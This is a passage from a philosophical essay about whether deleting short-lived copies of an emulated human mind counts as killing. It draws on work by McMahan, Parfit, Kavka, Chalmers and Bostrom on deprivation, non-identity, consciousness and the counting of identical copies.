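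The copy's situation differs from the mole's. Nagel observes that a mole can't appreciate sight, whereas people learn from living what goods death takes from them, and their future seems open-ended from the inside. The copy remembers decades of breakfasts and holidays, which give her no reason to expect an end at ten o'clock. Her limit is also much easier to lift than a human being's, since the operator can give her another hour just by leaving the computer on, while nobody could have given Tolstoy another forty years at 82.

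### An hour old, with forty years of memories

The deprivation account implies that a newborn's death is worse than a twenty-year-old's, because the newborn loses more years, yet many people think the twenty-year-old's death is worse. Jeff McMahan explains this judgment in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) using the idea of "time-relative interests". On this view, a person's present stake in a future good depends on how large the good is and on how closely things like memory, intention and character connect the person now to the person who would enjoy it. A baby will not remember being a baby and has no plans for adult life, so its ties to the adult it would become are weak.

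Suppose, with invented figures, that a newborn would have lived for 80 years and that the average strength of its ties to those years is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two gives a discounted loss of 8 years. A twenty-year-old with 60 years to come and ties of 0.6 loses 36. A copy of a forty-year-old, deleted after an hour, with 40 years to come and ties of 0.6, loses 24, the same as a biological forty-year-old with the same prospects. The newborn's steep discount is meant for beings without a past or plans. It does not apply to the copy, who remembers her schooldays, is halfway through a novel and meant to visit Venice in the spring, even though the operator started her only an hour earlier.

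But if only ties of memory and character matter, the copy also has a strong interest in the original's future, because the original will finish the novel and go to Venice. Deletion would then deprive her only of the difference between that future and one of her own, which is Parfit's argument again. McMahan would resist it because he connects both identity and rational concern for oneself with the continued working of the same brain. For a mind that moves between processors, something else would have to take the brain's place in his account, such as descent from the copy's last state.

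McMahan also distinguishes how bad a death is for the victim from how wrong it is to kill them. He bases the wrong of killing a person on respect, so killing an old man is no less wrong merely because he had fewer years to lose. Shooting a condemned prisoner an hour before the execution is still murder, and if McMahan is right, an operator likewise does little to justify deleting a copy by proving that it had almost no future.

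### Personites

So far, the case for calling deletion killing has assumed that a being who exists for an hour can have the same moral status as one who lives for eighty years. A puzzle about ordinary lives casts doubt on this. Some philosophers hold that people extend through time as roads extend through space. A road has stretches, and on this view so does a person. One stretch of Andrew might be Andrew during graduate school. Mark Johnston calls the person-like stretches "personites", and Eric Olson has raised the same worry about them. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out Johnston's argument in steps:

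1. Any possible person has moral status.
2. If two things have exactly the same intrinsic properties, then either both have moral status or neither does.
3. Every personite has the same intrinsic properties as some possible person.
4. Therefore every personite has moral status.

Johnston defends the third step by imagining a person who springs into existence fully formed, as Athena did from the head of Zeus, and who dies suddenly. A one-hour copy is very nearly such a person. The original's life between nine and ten contains a stretch that differs from the copy's run almost only in the work done.

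If personites have moral status, many ordinary acts wrong them. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* gives the example of Andrew, who endures graduate school because he expects a happy career in philosophy. The personite that ends with graduate school bears all of the hardship but never has the career. Kaiserman adds that keeping a promise burdens personites that did not exist when the person made it. Hardly anyone believes that studying for a degree or keeping a promise wrongs these shorter-lived beings. A defender of deletion can conclude that being just like a person for an hour is not enough for full moral status, and that the copy has no better claim to it than a personite.

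Unlike a personite, which shares its body and all its thoughts with a person who lives longer, the copy is a separate individual who shares hers with nobody. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* suggests that "distinct individual" in moral principles should have this narrower meaning, because it fits what people would judge even if they accepted that personites exist. Mark may make his own personite, Shorty, learn Hungarian, but Mark's neighbour may not enrol Mark in Hungarian classes without his consent. The copy is related to the original as the neighbour is to Mark.

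Anyone who makes moral status depend on whether something is part of a longer life must give up the second step, because that depends on what surrounds it. It seems better to leave the question of status open and look at how the stretch and the copy each end. When the stretch of the original's life from nine to ten ends, no thought is cut off. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* proposes that a personite "will" enjoy something if a later personite that is suitably continuous with it enjoys it. On this proposal, Andrew's career does compensate his graduate-school stretch. The copy has no such compensation, because nothing later is suitably continuous with her last thoughts.

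Kaiserman's solution is that people are momentary stages, which have a future because of their relations to later stages. Personites are strings of such stages, so they are not people and need no moral status of their own. On this theory, the copy at one minute to ten is as much a person as anyone else, but no later stage carries on from her. The objection from personites therefore fails to show that deleting a copy is harmless, though it does show that an hour of person-like existence only weakly supports the charge of killing unless one adds that nobody carries on from the end of that hour.

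People who call deletion killing may like the answer in *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) less. The paper defends the view that people's beliefs about themselves help determine where they begin and end. Whether a copy is one hour in the lawyer's life or someone new might then depend on which she sincerely believes herself to be, even among copies from the same saved state. Operators would have an obvious motive to encourage the first belief.

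### Archiving instead of deleting

Unlike the state saved at nine o'clock, an archive made at ten includes the copy's decision about her brother. If somebody restarts it, the mind that wakes develops directly out of the one that stopped. Nagel's remarks on suspended animation apply here. Someone frozen for three hundred years might experience only a sharp break, and if they have at least as much conscious life in total, there is no reason to pity them. They would still suffer real losses, such as friends who had died in the meantime, but these are much smaller than the loss of all future life.

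Nagel also points out that almost anyone would be indifferent to whether they died now or fell into a coma now and died in twenty years without waking. An archived copy whom nobody ever resumes is in the same position as the coma patient. If the chance that someone will resume her is *q*, and she would then get the whole future she would otherwise have had, her expected loss from archiving is (1 − *q*) times what she would lose if deleted. At a 5 percent chance of revival, archiving reduces her expected loss by only a twentieth.

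Archiving removes the wrong of killing only if the copy later runs for long enough to have the life that deletion would have taken from her. Until then it postpones the wrong, which has some value because a later operator can still run the copy. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups would solve the problem for Emma. They ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups, and warn that saving more of them reduces wrongful destruction but multiplies wrongful creation. In the standing example, an operator would have a thousand lawyers on file by ten o'clock, all with a claim to be woken, but no work for them. If the operator lets the storage contract lapse ten years later, the copies lose their futures then, although none of them has had a thought since the first morning.

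## The view that a brief life is acceptable if it is good

At nine o'clock a copy of the lawyer wakes feeling rested, with an interesting contract to draft. She enjoys the work, finishes it at five to ten and stops at ten without pain. The operator ran her only because it needed the contract. Someone can grant that she is a separate person whose life ends at ten and still find this acceptable, because the alternative was no copy at all, she was glad of her hour, and nobody is worse off.

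Ordinary attitudes to having children lend this view some support. Every parent starts a life that will end, and few people think that makes it wrong to start one. An hour is much shorter than a human lifetime, but it is hard to name a length below which a good life becomes worse than none. The hour could also be very good. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes digital minds whose lives are very happy and free of pain. An emulation has the emotional range of the person it came from, so it probably couldn't be that happy unless somebody altered it, but an operator can at least choose to copy it on a morning when it feels good.

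### Nobody is worse off

In 1994 Hanson applied much the same test from the original's side. He imagined an emulated contract lawyer who is indifferent to whether more people like her exist and gets an offer to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start from scratch, perhaps owing money for its hardware. Hanson thought she might plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. He concluded that most emulations would come to value life even when it is hard or short, because copies of the people who require the least to find life worth living would fill the market.

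The claim that nobody is worse off belongs to the non-identity problem, a puzzle in the ethics of having children that Parfit made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* derives it from the intuition that a choice can be wrong only if it is bad for someone, and the fact that who gets born depends on when and how their parents conceive them. Parfit imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now. Most people think she should wait some years and give her child a better start. But if she waits, a different egg will produce a different child. The child she has now will have a poor start but a life worth living, and would never have existed if she had waited. Her choice is therefore not bad for that child, and the intuition implies that it isn't wrong.

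An operator who relies on the non-identity argument is defending a conclusion that Parfit, the argument's best-known author, thought mistaken. He took the puzzle as evidence against the intuition that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and thought the right moral principle would not include that requirement.

The copy's case also differs from the girl's because the operator can give this particular copy more time, whereas the girl cannot give this particular child an older mother. If the operator loads the nine o'clock state, the same mind wakes whether the plan is to run it for an hour or for a year, and its first hour could go the same way, so the copy's existence does not depend on its life being short. Philosophers who accept the non-identity defence disagree about which cases it covers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, David Boonin applies it where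 a flawed life is the only one the person could have had. David Heyd appears to go further. On his view, if a couple can decide whether a child exists, their choice cannot make things worse for the child, even if they could have given the same child a better life. The operator needs something like Heyd's version, but Heyd also applies it to lives so bad that they are not worth having, which few people who defend running copies for a pleasant hour would want to do.

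The operator might answer that a longer run was never an option because the budget covered one hour per copy. But the operator set the budget, and it justifies at most the decision to start the copy. Stopping her at ten o'clock is a choice about a person who already exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. On that view, the operator gets no moral credit for starting a thousand contented copies, and once they are running, each has the same claim to good treatment as anyone else.

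In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue against the idea that a created mind owes its maker gratitude for its existence. They imagine a robot with a human-level mind that costs its owner $10 a month to maintain. The owner decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the protesting robot that it should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the maker of such a being probably has more duties towards it than towards a stranger, as parents do towards their children.

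### The slave child

In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Kavka tests the non-identity defence with a harsher case. For $50,000, a couple sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man who will keep it as a slave. As *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells it, the couple want the money for a yacht, and the master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The child has a life worth living, would say so if asked, and doesn't wish he had never been born. Without the contract, the couple would have had a different child, conceived at another moment, or no child at all.

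Everything the operator said about the copy is also true of this child. He would not otherwise have existed, he is glad to be alive, and nobody is worse off. Kavka still calls the couple's conduct outrageous, and nearly everyone agrees. If they are right, the fact that a life is better than no life does not by itself justify creating someone to be used.

Kavka's own explanation extends Kant's rule against treating people merely as a means to cover bringing them into existence. The rule still allows creating someone partly because they will be useful. Farming families have often wanted children partly for their labour, and people do not usually condemn them if they also cared for the children and let them grow up to leave. But the operator plans nothing for the copy after the contract is drafted. Even if her hour is delightful, the operator has a use for her only while she is working.

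Other philosophers say that the couple violate the child's right not to be born a slave. Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect have waived such a right. Similarly, surgeons may cut open an unconscious patient who urgently needs a heart operation, because they can assume that he would agree. David Velleman replies that being glad to have been born does not waive the right. The surgical comparison also fits the operator poorly, because the surgeon has no gentler way to save the patient, whereas the operator could let the copy keep running.

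A better objection to the argument from rights concerns a couple who are slaves themselves, cannot escape, and know that any child of theirs will be born a slave. If creating a slave always violates the child's right, they do wrong by having a child, which seems cruel to say. An account based on exploitation avoids this result, because the couple with the yacht take unfair advantage of their child and the enslaved couple do not. The same distinction applies to operators. If a data centre is going to lose power for good at ten o'clock, and its owner starts some copies at nine so that they can enjoy the last hour, the owner resembles the enslaved couple. An operator who deletes the copies at ten to free the processors for the next customer resembles the couple with the yacht.

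Boonin defends even Kavka's couple. He thinks people condemn them because a poor life is usually a sign that somebody has made the person worse off, and it is hard to keep in mind that nobody has here. But philosophers have kept this distinction clearly in mind for decades, and most still condemn the couple.

The operator can make a more promising reply, that the case is troubling mostly because it involves slavery. A lawyer who spends an hour drafting a contract, as she does most mornings, has not obviously spent it as a slave. This reply is convincing only if the copy's hour differs from a slave's, as it might if she could refuse the work, or ask to run for longer and sometimes be allowed to. The operator in the standing example offers neither option, and whether the lawyer can agree to the terms before she is copied is a separate question. The argument that the hour is good is a much stronger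 defence if the operator gives the copies some say in what happens when it ends.

Bonnie Steinbock proposes a different standard, a decent minimum. Under this standard, parents wrong a child if its life lacks a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. An hour of drafting offers the copy some pleasure and little else, but she remembers forty years of learning and friendship. Whether she falls below the minimum depends on whether her hour is a whole life or the latest part of a long one.

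### A thousand hours, divided two ways

Together, the copies in the standing example have 1,000 hours of experience, or about 42 days, and 1,000 endings. If the operator instead ran one copy for 1,000 hours, there would be the same amount of experience but only one ending.

The table compares the two plans, giving each good hour a value of 1. The other figures are also invented.

| Way of counting | 1,000 runs of one hour | One run of 1,000 hours |
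|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtract 10 for each new life; every run is a new life | −9,000 | 990 |
| Subtract 10 for each new life; every run continues the original's life | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtract 2 for each ending | −1,000 | 998 |

If only welfare counts, the plans are equally good. Deleting a copy is then bad only because it prevents good hours, and the next copy on the same processor makes up for them. If fresh copies enjoyed their hours even one percent more than a long-running copy did, the short runs would be better, with a total welfare of 1,010 rather than 1,000.

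In ordinary cases, many people believe that extending a happy life is better than creating a new one, even when the total welfare is equal, as Masny (2025) observes in *Extension and replacement*. Explaining why is harder. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, Arrhenius examines two theories that might justify the belief and rejects both.

The first is critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. The table sets the threshold at 10, so each one-hour life counts as 1 − 10 = −9. This strongly favours the long run, but it also makes a thousand pleasant one-hour lives, at −9,000 in total, worse than nothing. On this view they are even worse than one new copy suffering for 5,000 hours, which counts as −5,010 if each hour of suffering has a value of −1. Population ethicists call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

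The result in the table's third row depends on what counts as a new life. If each copy's hour is a further part of the lawyer's existing life, the operator adds no new lives and the theory subtracts nothing, which changes the result for the thousand copies by 10,000 units. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the problem with a choice between creating Tut\*, who may or may not be an earlier person called Tut resuming his life, and creating Bukayo, an entirely new person whose life would be slightly better. Adding up welfare favours Bukayo, but a critical-level view favours Tut\* if Tut's life would resume and Bukayo if it would not.

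Under the second theory, which Arrhenius calls comparativism, an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. This seems to capture the copy's complaint, but it leads to a strange result when there are a thousand copies. The operator had 1,000 hours of computing and gave each copy one hour, but could have given all of it to any one copy, so each is 999 hours short of what she could have had. Their shortfalls add up to 999,000 hours, although the operator had only 1,000 to give.

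On a simpler approach, an ending is bad in itself, apart from the hours it prevents, perhaps because it cuts off someone's plans or involves treating a person as disposable. A one-hour run is then worth starting only if its ending is less bad than one good hour is good. The long run would be worth starting even if its ending were nearly a thousand times worse than that, so it is the safer plan even without an exact figure for how bad an ending is. Anyone who thinks a person's death is worse than missing a pleasant hour should prefer the long run and doubt whether the short ones are worth starting.

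*The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion* approaches very short lives by small steps. Alice can live happily for 80 years, or Alice and Bob can each live for 79. The second option seems better, and so does adding Charlie if all three live for 78. Repeating this seems to lead to a huge number of people who each live for a minute. It does not lead that far if each step adds only one person and takes a year from everybody. Total years peak at 1,640, when 40 people live for 41 years each, then fall to 80, when 80 people live for one year each. To reach lives of a minute or an hour, the number of people must grow fast enough at every step to make up for the lost time. Copying makes such growth easy, so an operator could continue the steps further than any parents could.

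Adding up welfare hour by hour also leaves out goods that take longer than an hour. A copy with 1,000 waking hours, or about two months, can call her brother, visit him, quarrel with him and make up. A one-hour copy can only make the call. If a reconciliation is worth more than the pleasant moments in it, the two plans do not produce equal welfare.

### What the hour would be like

All of these sums assume that the hour is good. Operators would have some reason to make it good, because comfortable workers usually work better. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* describes how this might work, using the example of a continuing emulation that takes a holiday every day. Each morning the operator makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although the operator supplies each holiday only once.

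Short runs can also spare copies some fatigue. The review quotes Hanson's figures, by which mental performance falls about 0.1 percent a minute during work and recovers about 1 percent a minute during rest. After an hour's work, a copy is about 6 percent below her best and needs about six minutes to recover. A copy who works for 1,000 hours would need about 100 hours of breaks. An operator running one-hour copies avoids these breaks by deleting each one just as she gets tired. These figures measure performance, though, and are weak evidence about mood. A copy who has just come back from a holiday may be in excellent spirits, or she may be dismayed to find that she is one of the thousand who have to work.

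The copy may also know that she will be deleted at ten. If knowing this spoils the last ten minutes of every run, a thousand copies have about 167 bad hours in total, while one long-running copy has ten bad minutes. The operator could hide the time of deletion or pretend that the copy won't be deleted. On the view that only feelings matter, this deception is acceptable as long as the copies never find out.

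Isolation can be a problem even in a short run, although plenty of people enjoy an hour alone. The copy remembers a husband who is at home with the original, and the operator might not let her call him. The danger is greater over longer runs. Hanson warned that an emulation without some connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, considers giving an isolated emulation a simulated world that seems full of other people, but notes the obvious reply that a life based on such deception may have no value, whatever the emulation believes about it.

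qntm's 2021 short story *Lena* imagines what operators might do with such freedom. It is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first human brain scan that anyone could run. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, was in good spirits when he was scanned, so his copies wake up cheerful, while most other people's copies panic. Users have found by trial and error that his copies work best if they believe the year is 2033, soon after the scan, because later dates make them ask awkward questions. Before he died, Acevedo wanted every copy deleted. Long after his death, users still tell the copies that he is alive and well, because the truth makes them withdraw.

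The story is fiction and is not evidence of what operators would do, but as a thought experiment it challenges the view that a brief life is acceptable if it is pleasant. Some of Acevedo's copies spend their time in a good mood, doing work they think important, but their contentment depends on lies that they would be horrified to discover. Finding lies that work also harms copies. If an operator tests fifty briefings on twenty copies each, a thousand copies will have run before the real work starts, many of them alarmed or miserable. Hanson anticipated something similar in 1994, when he wrote that somebody could change emulations' values quickly by combining drugs, or even torture, with the ability to start again from the same state. He did not recommend this, and thought that people's values probably varied enough to make it unnecessary.

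Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are particularly concerned that people will be tempted to build human-level minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. A related worry applies when an operator chooses copies who do not mind their situation, since a copy's cheerfulness may result from that choice rather than from good treatment.

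In *Malthusian copying*, a 2012 post replying to Hanson's forecasts, Stuart Armstrong argued that the competition Hanson described would favour emulations that want to live, whether or not they are happy. Emulations would have no savings and wages that barely covered their hardware, so one whose job paid slightly less than expected could no longer afford to run. Armstrong therefore feared a world in which huge numbers of unhappy emulations cling to life and die anyway. One reply is that most people in history were poor, and that it would be arrogant to declare their lives not worth living. But this reply depends on the other things in those lives, such as children, festivals and days of rest, which competition might remove from an emulation's life. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, leaves open whether emulations that worked all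 the time would be happy.

For a one-hour copy, gladness to be alive is even weaker evidence that the hour was good. If a copy runs from nine to ten o'clock and someone asks her at five to ten whether she is glad to exist, she will probably think of her husband, her schooldays and the novel she is halfway through, and say yes. Nearly everything she is glad of happened before nine, and most of it belongs to the original's life as much as to hers. She would give the same answer after an hour of tedium. To learn whether the hour was good, the operator would have to ask about the hour itself, and the copy would have to know the truth about her situation and have nothing to fear from saying no.

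## Whether a run has a subject, and how many subjects a thousand runs have

Asking a copy whether her hour was good is useful only if she felt something during it. An emulation of the lawyer would sound pleased or tired whenever the lawyer would, but it might still have no experiences. In that case, deleting it would not end a life. Even if one run produces experience, a thousand runs may not always produce a thousand times as much.

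### The case against conscious emulations

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued about this for years with Hanson, his colleague and friend. Hanson's book on emulated workers says little about biological people, and Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that this makes sense only if emulations are literally conscious. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he calls them people because the book would be unreadable otherwise, and that he makes no philosophical claim by doing so. Caplan thinks the question of consciousness is decisive, because it is nonsense to talk about emulations' welfare if they feel nothing.

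One of Caplan's arguments, from a later post on Econlib, is that acting conscious is not enough to show that something is conscious. People can't observe each other's feelings and have to infer them, but many things express feelings without having any. A diary can describe heartbreak, and *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than a mouse ever will, but only the mouse seems conscious.

This is a good argument against trusting words alone, but it is weak against emulations, because an emulation reproduces a brain's internal causes and a diary doesn't. One of Caplan's readers replied similarly that emulations would be conscious because they process information exactly as he does.

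Caplan also argued on Econlib in 2009 that neurology shows at most that thoughts and feelings need a biological brain. He sees no more reason to expect a computer simulation of a brain to feel pain than to expect it to put out a fire, as a real brain could if you poured it over the flames. Hanson replies in *Beware Concept Intuitions* that Caplan trusts his concepts too much. Caplan finds it obvious that nothing can be both mind and matter, but Hanson argues that human concepts evolved to help our ancestors organise what they saw and can't show what is impossible. That is a fair answer to Caplan's appeal to the obvious, though it gives no reason to think that an emulation feels anything.

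The philosopher John Searle held that consciousness comes from causal powers of the biological brain, which a program doesn't acquire by going through the same steps. In a passage that Nick Bostrom (2006) quotes in *Quantity of experience*, Searle imagines doctors gradually replacing your brain with silicon. Your conscious experience shrinks, but your behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say, without your control, that you see something red.

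If this could happen, a copy's cheerful report at five to ten would be worthless as evidence. But it is hard to see where in her brain Searle's patient could be panicking. The chips do everything the old neurons did, so the remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, and nothing has changed that could produce the new thought "I am going blind".

### The functionalist reply

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) defends the opposite view, functionalism, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but says we understand no better how neurons could be.

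His main argument also uses gradual replacement. Tiny machines replace a person's neurons one by one, each with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. She behaves normally throughout and goes on saying that she is conscious. Chalmers considers three things that might happen to her experience:

1. It vanishes at a single replacement. One can then split that replacement into ten smaller ones and ask again. Eventually, either the experience fades over several steps, or all of it depends on one neuron or part of a neuron, which seems extremely unlikely.
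2. It fades. Halfway through, she may see only in black and white, or no longer hear anything, while sincerely believing that nothing has changed. A normal person would be badly wrong about her own experience.
3. It stays. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and if it stays until the last neuron has gone, a full emulation is conscious too.

Chalmers makes a related argument that the emulation's experiences would also be of the same kind. If red things looked green to the silicon version, switching a person back and forth between neurons and chips would make her colours flip without her noticing. He concludes that systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states. This lets him answer Caplan's comparison with fire. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on the material, but a simulated computer is a computer. The comparison assumes that consciousness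 depends on the material, as wetness does, which is what the two sides disagree about.

A commenter on Caplan's 2009 post objected, correctly, that small steps can add up. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one by one with bits of plastic, no single replacement would make a noticeable difference, yet she would end up dead. But plastic does none of a neuron's work, so her behaviour would break down along the way. The fading Chalmers describes is strange because the patient's behaviour stays intact throughout.

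Chalmers's argument covers only emulations that copy every relevant part perfectly, and it assumes that a computer can calculate what each part does. If an operator simplified the neurons to use fewer processors, the emulated lawyer might draft a contract just as well, but the argument would give much less reason to think she feels anything.

### What doubt requires of an operator

In another post, Caplan predicted that most emulations would effectively be slaves. Owners would run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives to find out what they could do, then threaten the others with pain unless they performed as well. He called this a great outcome for humans if emulations are not conscious, because they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. On this view, deleting the lawyer's copy harms nobody. It isn't forgetting either, because nobody experienced the hour, and the original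 is probably an emulation too and so would not be conscious.

If Chalmers is right, the copy is a conscious subject, but it remains open whether she survives in the original after she is deleted. He points out that he and a perfect twin would have the same conscious states, yet he would die if somebody killed him and spared the twin. Functionalism therefore implies that the copy has experiences she could lose, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether deletion is killing or forgetting.

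The two men also disagree about what the public will believe. Chalmers expects that once people have friends with partly replaced brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends are conscious. Caplan expects that most people and their legal systems won't see emulations as human. Either forecast could come true whether or not emulations are conscious, so an operator can't rely on public opinion to determine whether they are.

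Some precautions are worth taking even if the chance that emulations are conscious is fairly low. Suppose an operator puts that chance at 20 percent and could spare each of 1,000 copies ten minutes of distress by rewriting the briefing. The rewrite would take an afternoon and prevent an expected 0.2 × 167 hours, or about 33 hours, of distress. Not starting the copies is safer still, since nobody is harmed whether or not emulations are conscious, but the operator then has to get the contracts drafted some other way.

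Caution can also do harm. Caplan warns that if emulations feel nothing, giving up human welfare for their sake achieves nothing, and that preferring a world of trillions of them and no humans could be the greatest moral error ever made. Uncertainty about whether copies can feel is a good reason to spend money on sparing them pain, but a much weaker reason to give up human lives to make room for them.

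### One stream of experience or two

Suppose emulations are conscious, and the operator starts two copies from the nine o'clock state with the same briefing and virtual office. The computers are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same results, and both copies have exactly the same thoughts. Bostrom uses "Duplication" for the view that there are two streams of experience in such a case, and "Unification" for the view that there is only one. He sets aside whether there are two persons, which is a separate question because someone could hold that one person has two identical experiences at once.

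Bostrom's first argument for Duplication starts from a case of pain. Suppose someone is considering copying a brain that is in agony. If Duplication is true, they have a strong reason not to, because the copy would add a second agony. Under Unification it would add none, so someone who cares only about pleasure and pain would have no reason to object. Bostrom thinks it far-fetched that torturing a person could matter less because an exact copy of their brain state exists elsewhere.

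He then extends the argument to the whole universe. If the universe is infinite, as he thought the data suggested, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. On Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because each experience would occur anyway. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it reaches a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

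This is persuasive, but an infinite universe is awkward for Duplication too. If infinitely many beings are already in agony, adding one more leaves the total infinite. A defender of Duplication can at least say that torturing someone causes an agony that would not otherwise have occurred, but that makes no difference if we compare only totals.

Bostrom also has an argument against Unification that doesn't depend on ethics. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will measure 3.1 kelvin by mistake, but far more will measure 2.7, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If Unification is true, each exact experience of reading a thermometer occurs only once, however many observers have it. Correct readings would then be no more common than mistaken ones, and people could learn much less about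 the world from measurements.

Arnold Zuboff, the only explicit supporter of Unification Bostrom found, used it to argue that all conscious life belongs to a single person. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until the brains have exchanged all their matter. If you are one of these brains, you never seem to move across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two identical streams throughout. Whether the brains or only their matter changed places is a question about identity, and the answer doesn't affect the number of streams.

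In a 2016 interview with Cerullo, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions but doesn't endorse an intermediate possibility, that a person and a running backup form one consciousness until their experiences diverge. For copies started from one saved state, this view gives the same number of subjects as Unification, as long as their experiences don't become identical again after diverging.

The table shows how many hours of experience there are under each view, assuming that copies with different tasks think identically for their first ten seconds, until they hear different instructions.

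| What the operator runs | Duplication | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies with identical inputs for an hour | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |
| One copy for an hour, then the same hour again | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 copies with different tasks | 1,000 hours | about 997 hours |

In the standing example, shown in the last row, the dispute affects less than three hours in a thousand. It could still matter a little if waking is frightening, since there would be either a thousand moments of fright or one. Even that overlap between copies disappears if the emulation imitates the noise in neurons with random numbers that differ for each copy.

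An operator also has little reason to run identical copies, because a thousand identical lawyers would all write the same contract. The main exception is checking for errors by running the same hour of a lawyer's work on three computers and comparing the results. Whether this triples the lawyer's experience depends partly on how the computers are connected.

### Partly separated computers

Bostrom examines how the connections affect the number of subjects by imagining one computer split into two. The computer is made of copper wire and runs a conscious program. He draws an imaginary plane along the middle of every wire, where no current crosses it, then inserts a thin sheet of insulation along the plane and pulls the halves apart. This leaves two computers running the same program. If Duplication is true, a second stream of experience must begin at some point in this process.

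The second stream must begin when the two halves are insulated from each other, since drawing an imaginary plane between them changes nothing and moving them apart after insulation hardly seems to matter. Before the insulation, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards, each half works independently and would compute something different if it received different inputs. On this account, that possibility makes them two minds, even if they never diverge.

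Technicians can add the insulation gradually. Suppose they duplicate one component at a time but rejoin the wires after each. There is still only one stream of experience, because a single component is much too simple to have experiences of its own. As the separate stretches grow longer, parts of a second stream appear, and eventually the whole of it. An operator who combines the results of three processors after every tiny step to check for errors is therefore probably running one lawyer. If the three computers run separately and the operator compares only the finished contracts, there are three lawyers.

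Bostrom suggests that a run on unreliable parts might contain a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. Suppose each component has a 99 percent chance of giving the right output, and on one run they all do, so that the run exactly matches a normal one. If the parts were perfectly reliable, there would be a full stream of experience, and if their outputs were completely random, there would be none. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience switches on at some exact level of reliability between the two, so he suggests that its quantity varies smoothly.

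A pain whose quantity falls from 1 to 0.3 feels just the same to whoever has it. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense in which there is less when one person has a headache instead of two people. There may instead be no fact about whether such an unreliable machine runs the program, though Bostrom thinks fractions could make that vague idea more precise. Operators will rarely need fractions to deal with unreliable machines, because such machines are so unlikely to get every step right by luck. At 99 percent reliability per step, the chance of getting just 1,000 steps right in a row is about 1 in 23,000.

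The idea also weakens Chalmers's argument. Chalmers thought it implausible that experience would fade during neural replacement, because the person would have to miss dramatic changes in her own experience. If only the quantity of her experience fell, she would have no change to miss. Bostrom says this undermines one argument for functionalism but does not show that functionalism is false. It is also unclear why the quantity should fall in Chalmers's case. In Bostrom's example it falls because the parts become less reliable, but Chalmers's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replace.

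### A hundred identical worlds

Accepting Duplication doesn't settle how much each extra copy matters. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines a being called Omega who tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation. There are 100 identical copies of it, all exactly in step and none affecting the others, and the organisation running them has nearly run out of money. You must choose for it:

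- Option A shuts down 99 copies and keeps the last one running until the end of the universe.
- Option B stakes the remaining money on a fair bet at 99 to 1. If the organisation wins, all 100 copies continue. If it loses, all of them stop.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a utilitarian who gives every copy full value should be indifferent between them. Wei Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too. The intuition behind this preference, which Wei Dai calls "identical copy immortality", is that extra identical copies add little, and destroying some of them loses little as long as one remains.

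One commenter replied that people who dislike risk will choose A even if every copy counts fully. Another answered that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. To avoid risks with copies for the same reason, they would have to think that the first copy matters more than the hundredth, which is the view that needs explaining.

Option A may seem obvious partly because option B has a 99 percent chance of ending the human race. Someone can want very much for humanity to continue and still think that each copy's pain counts in full. We can separate these two views by replacing survival with an hour of agony, so that the choice is between one copy suffering for certain and a 1 percent chance that all 100 suffer. Anyone who thinks identical copies add little should take the gamble, because 100 copies suffering would be hardly worse than one.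 Taking the gamble seems a much less obvious choice than A did.

Variety among minds may matter too. A commenter imagined nine identical Bobs and one Alice, where eight of the ten must die, and thought it clearly better for eight Bobs to die than to choose the eight at random.

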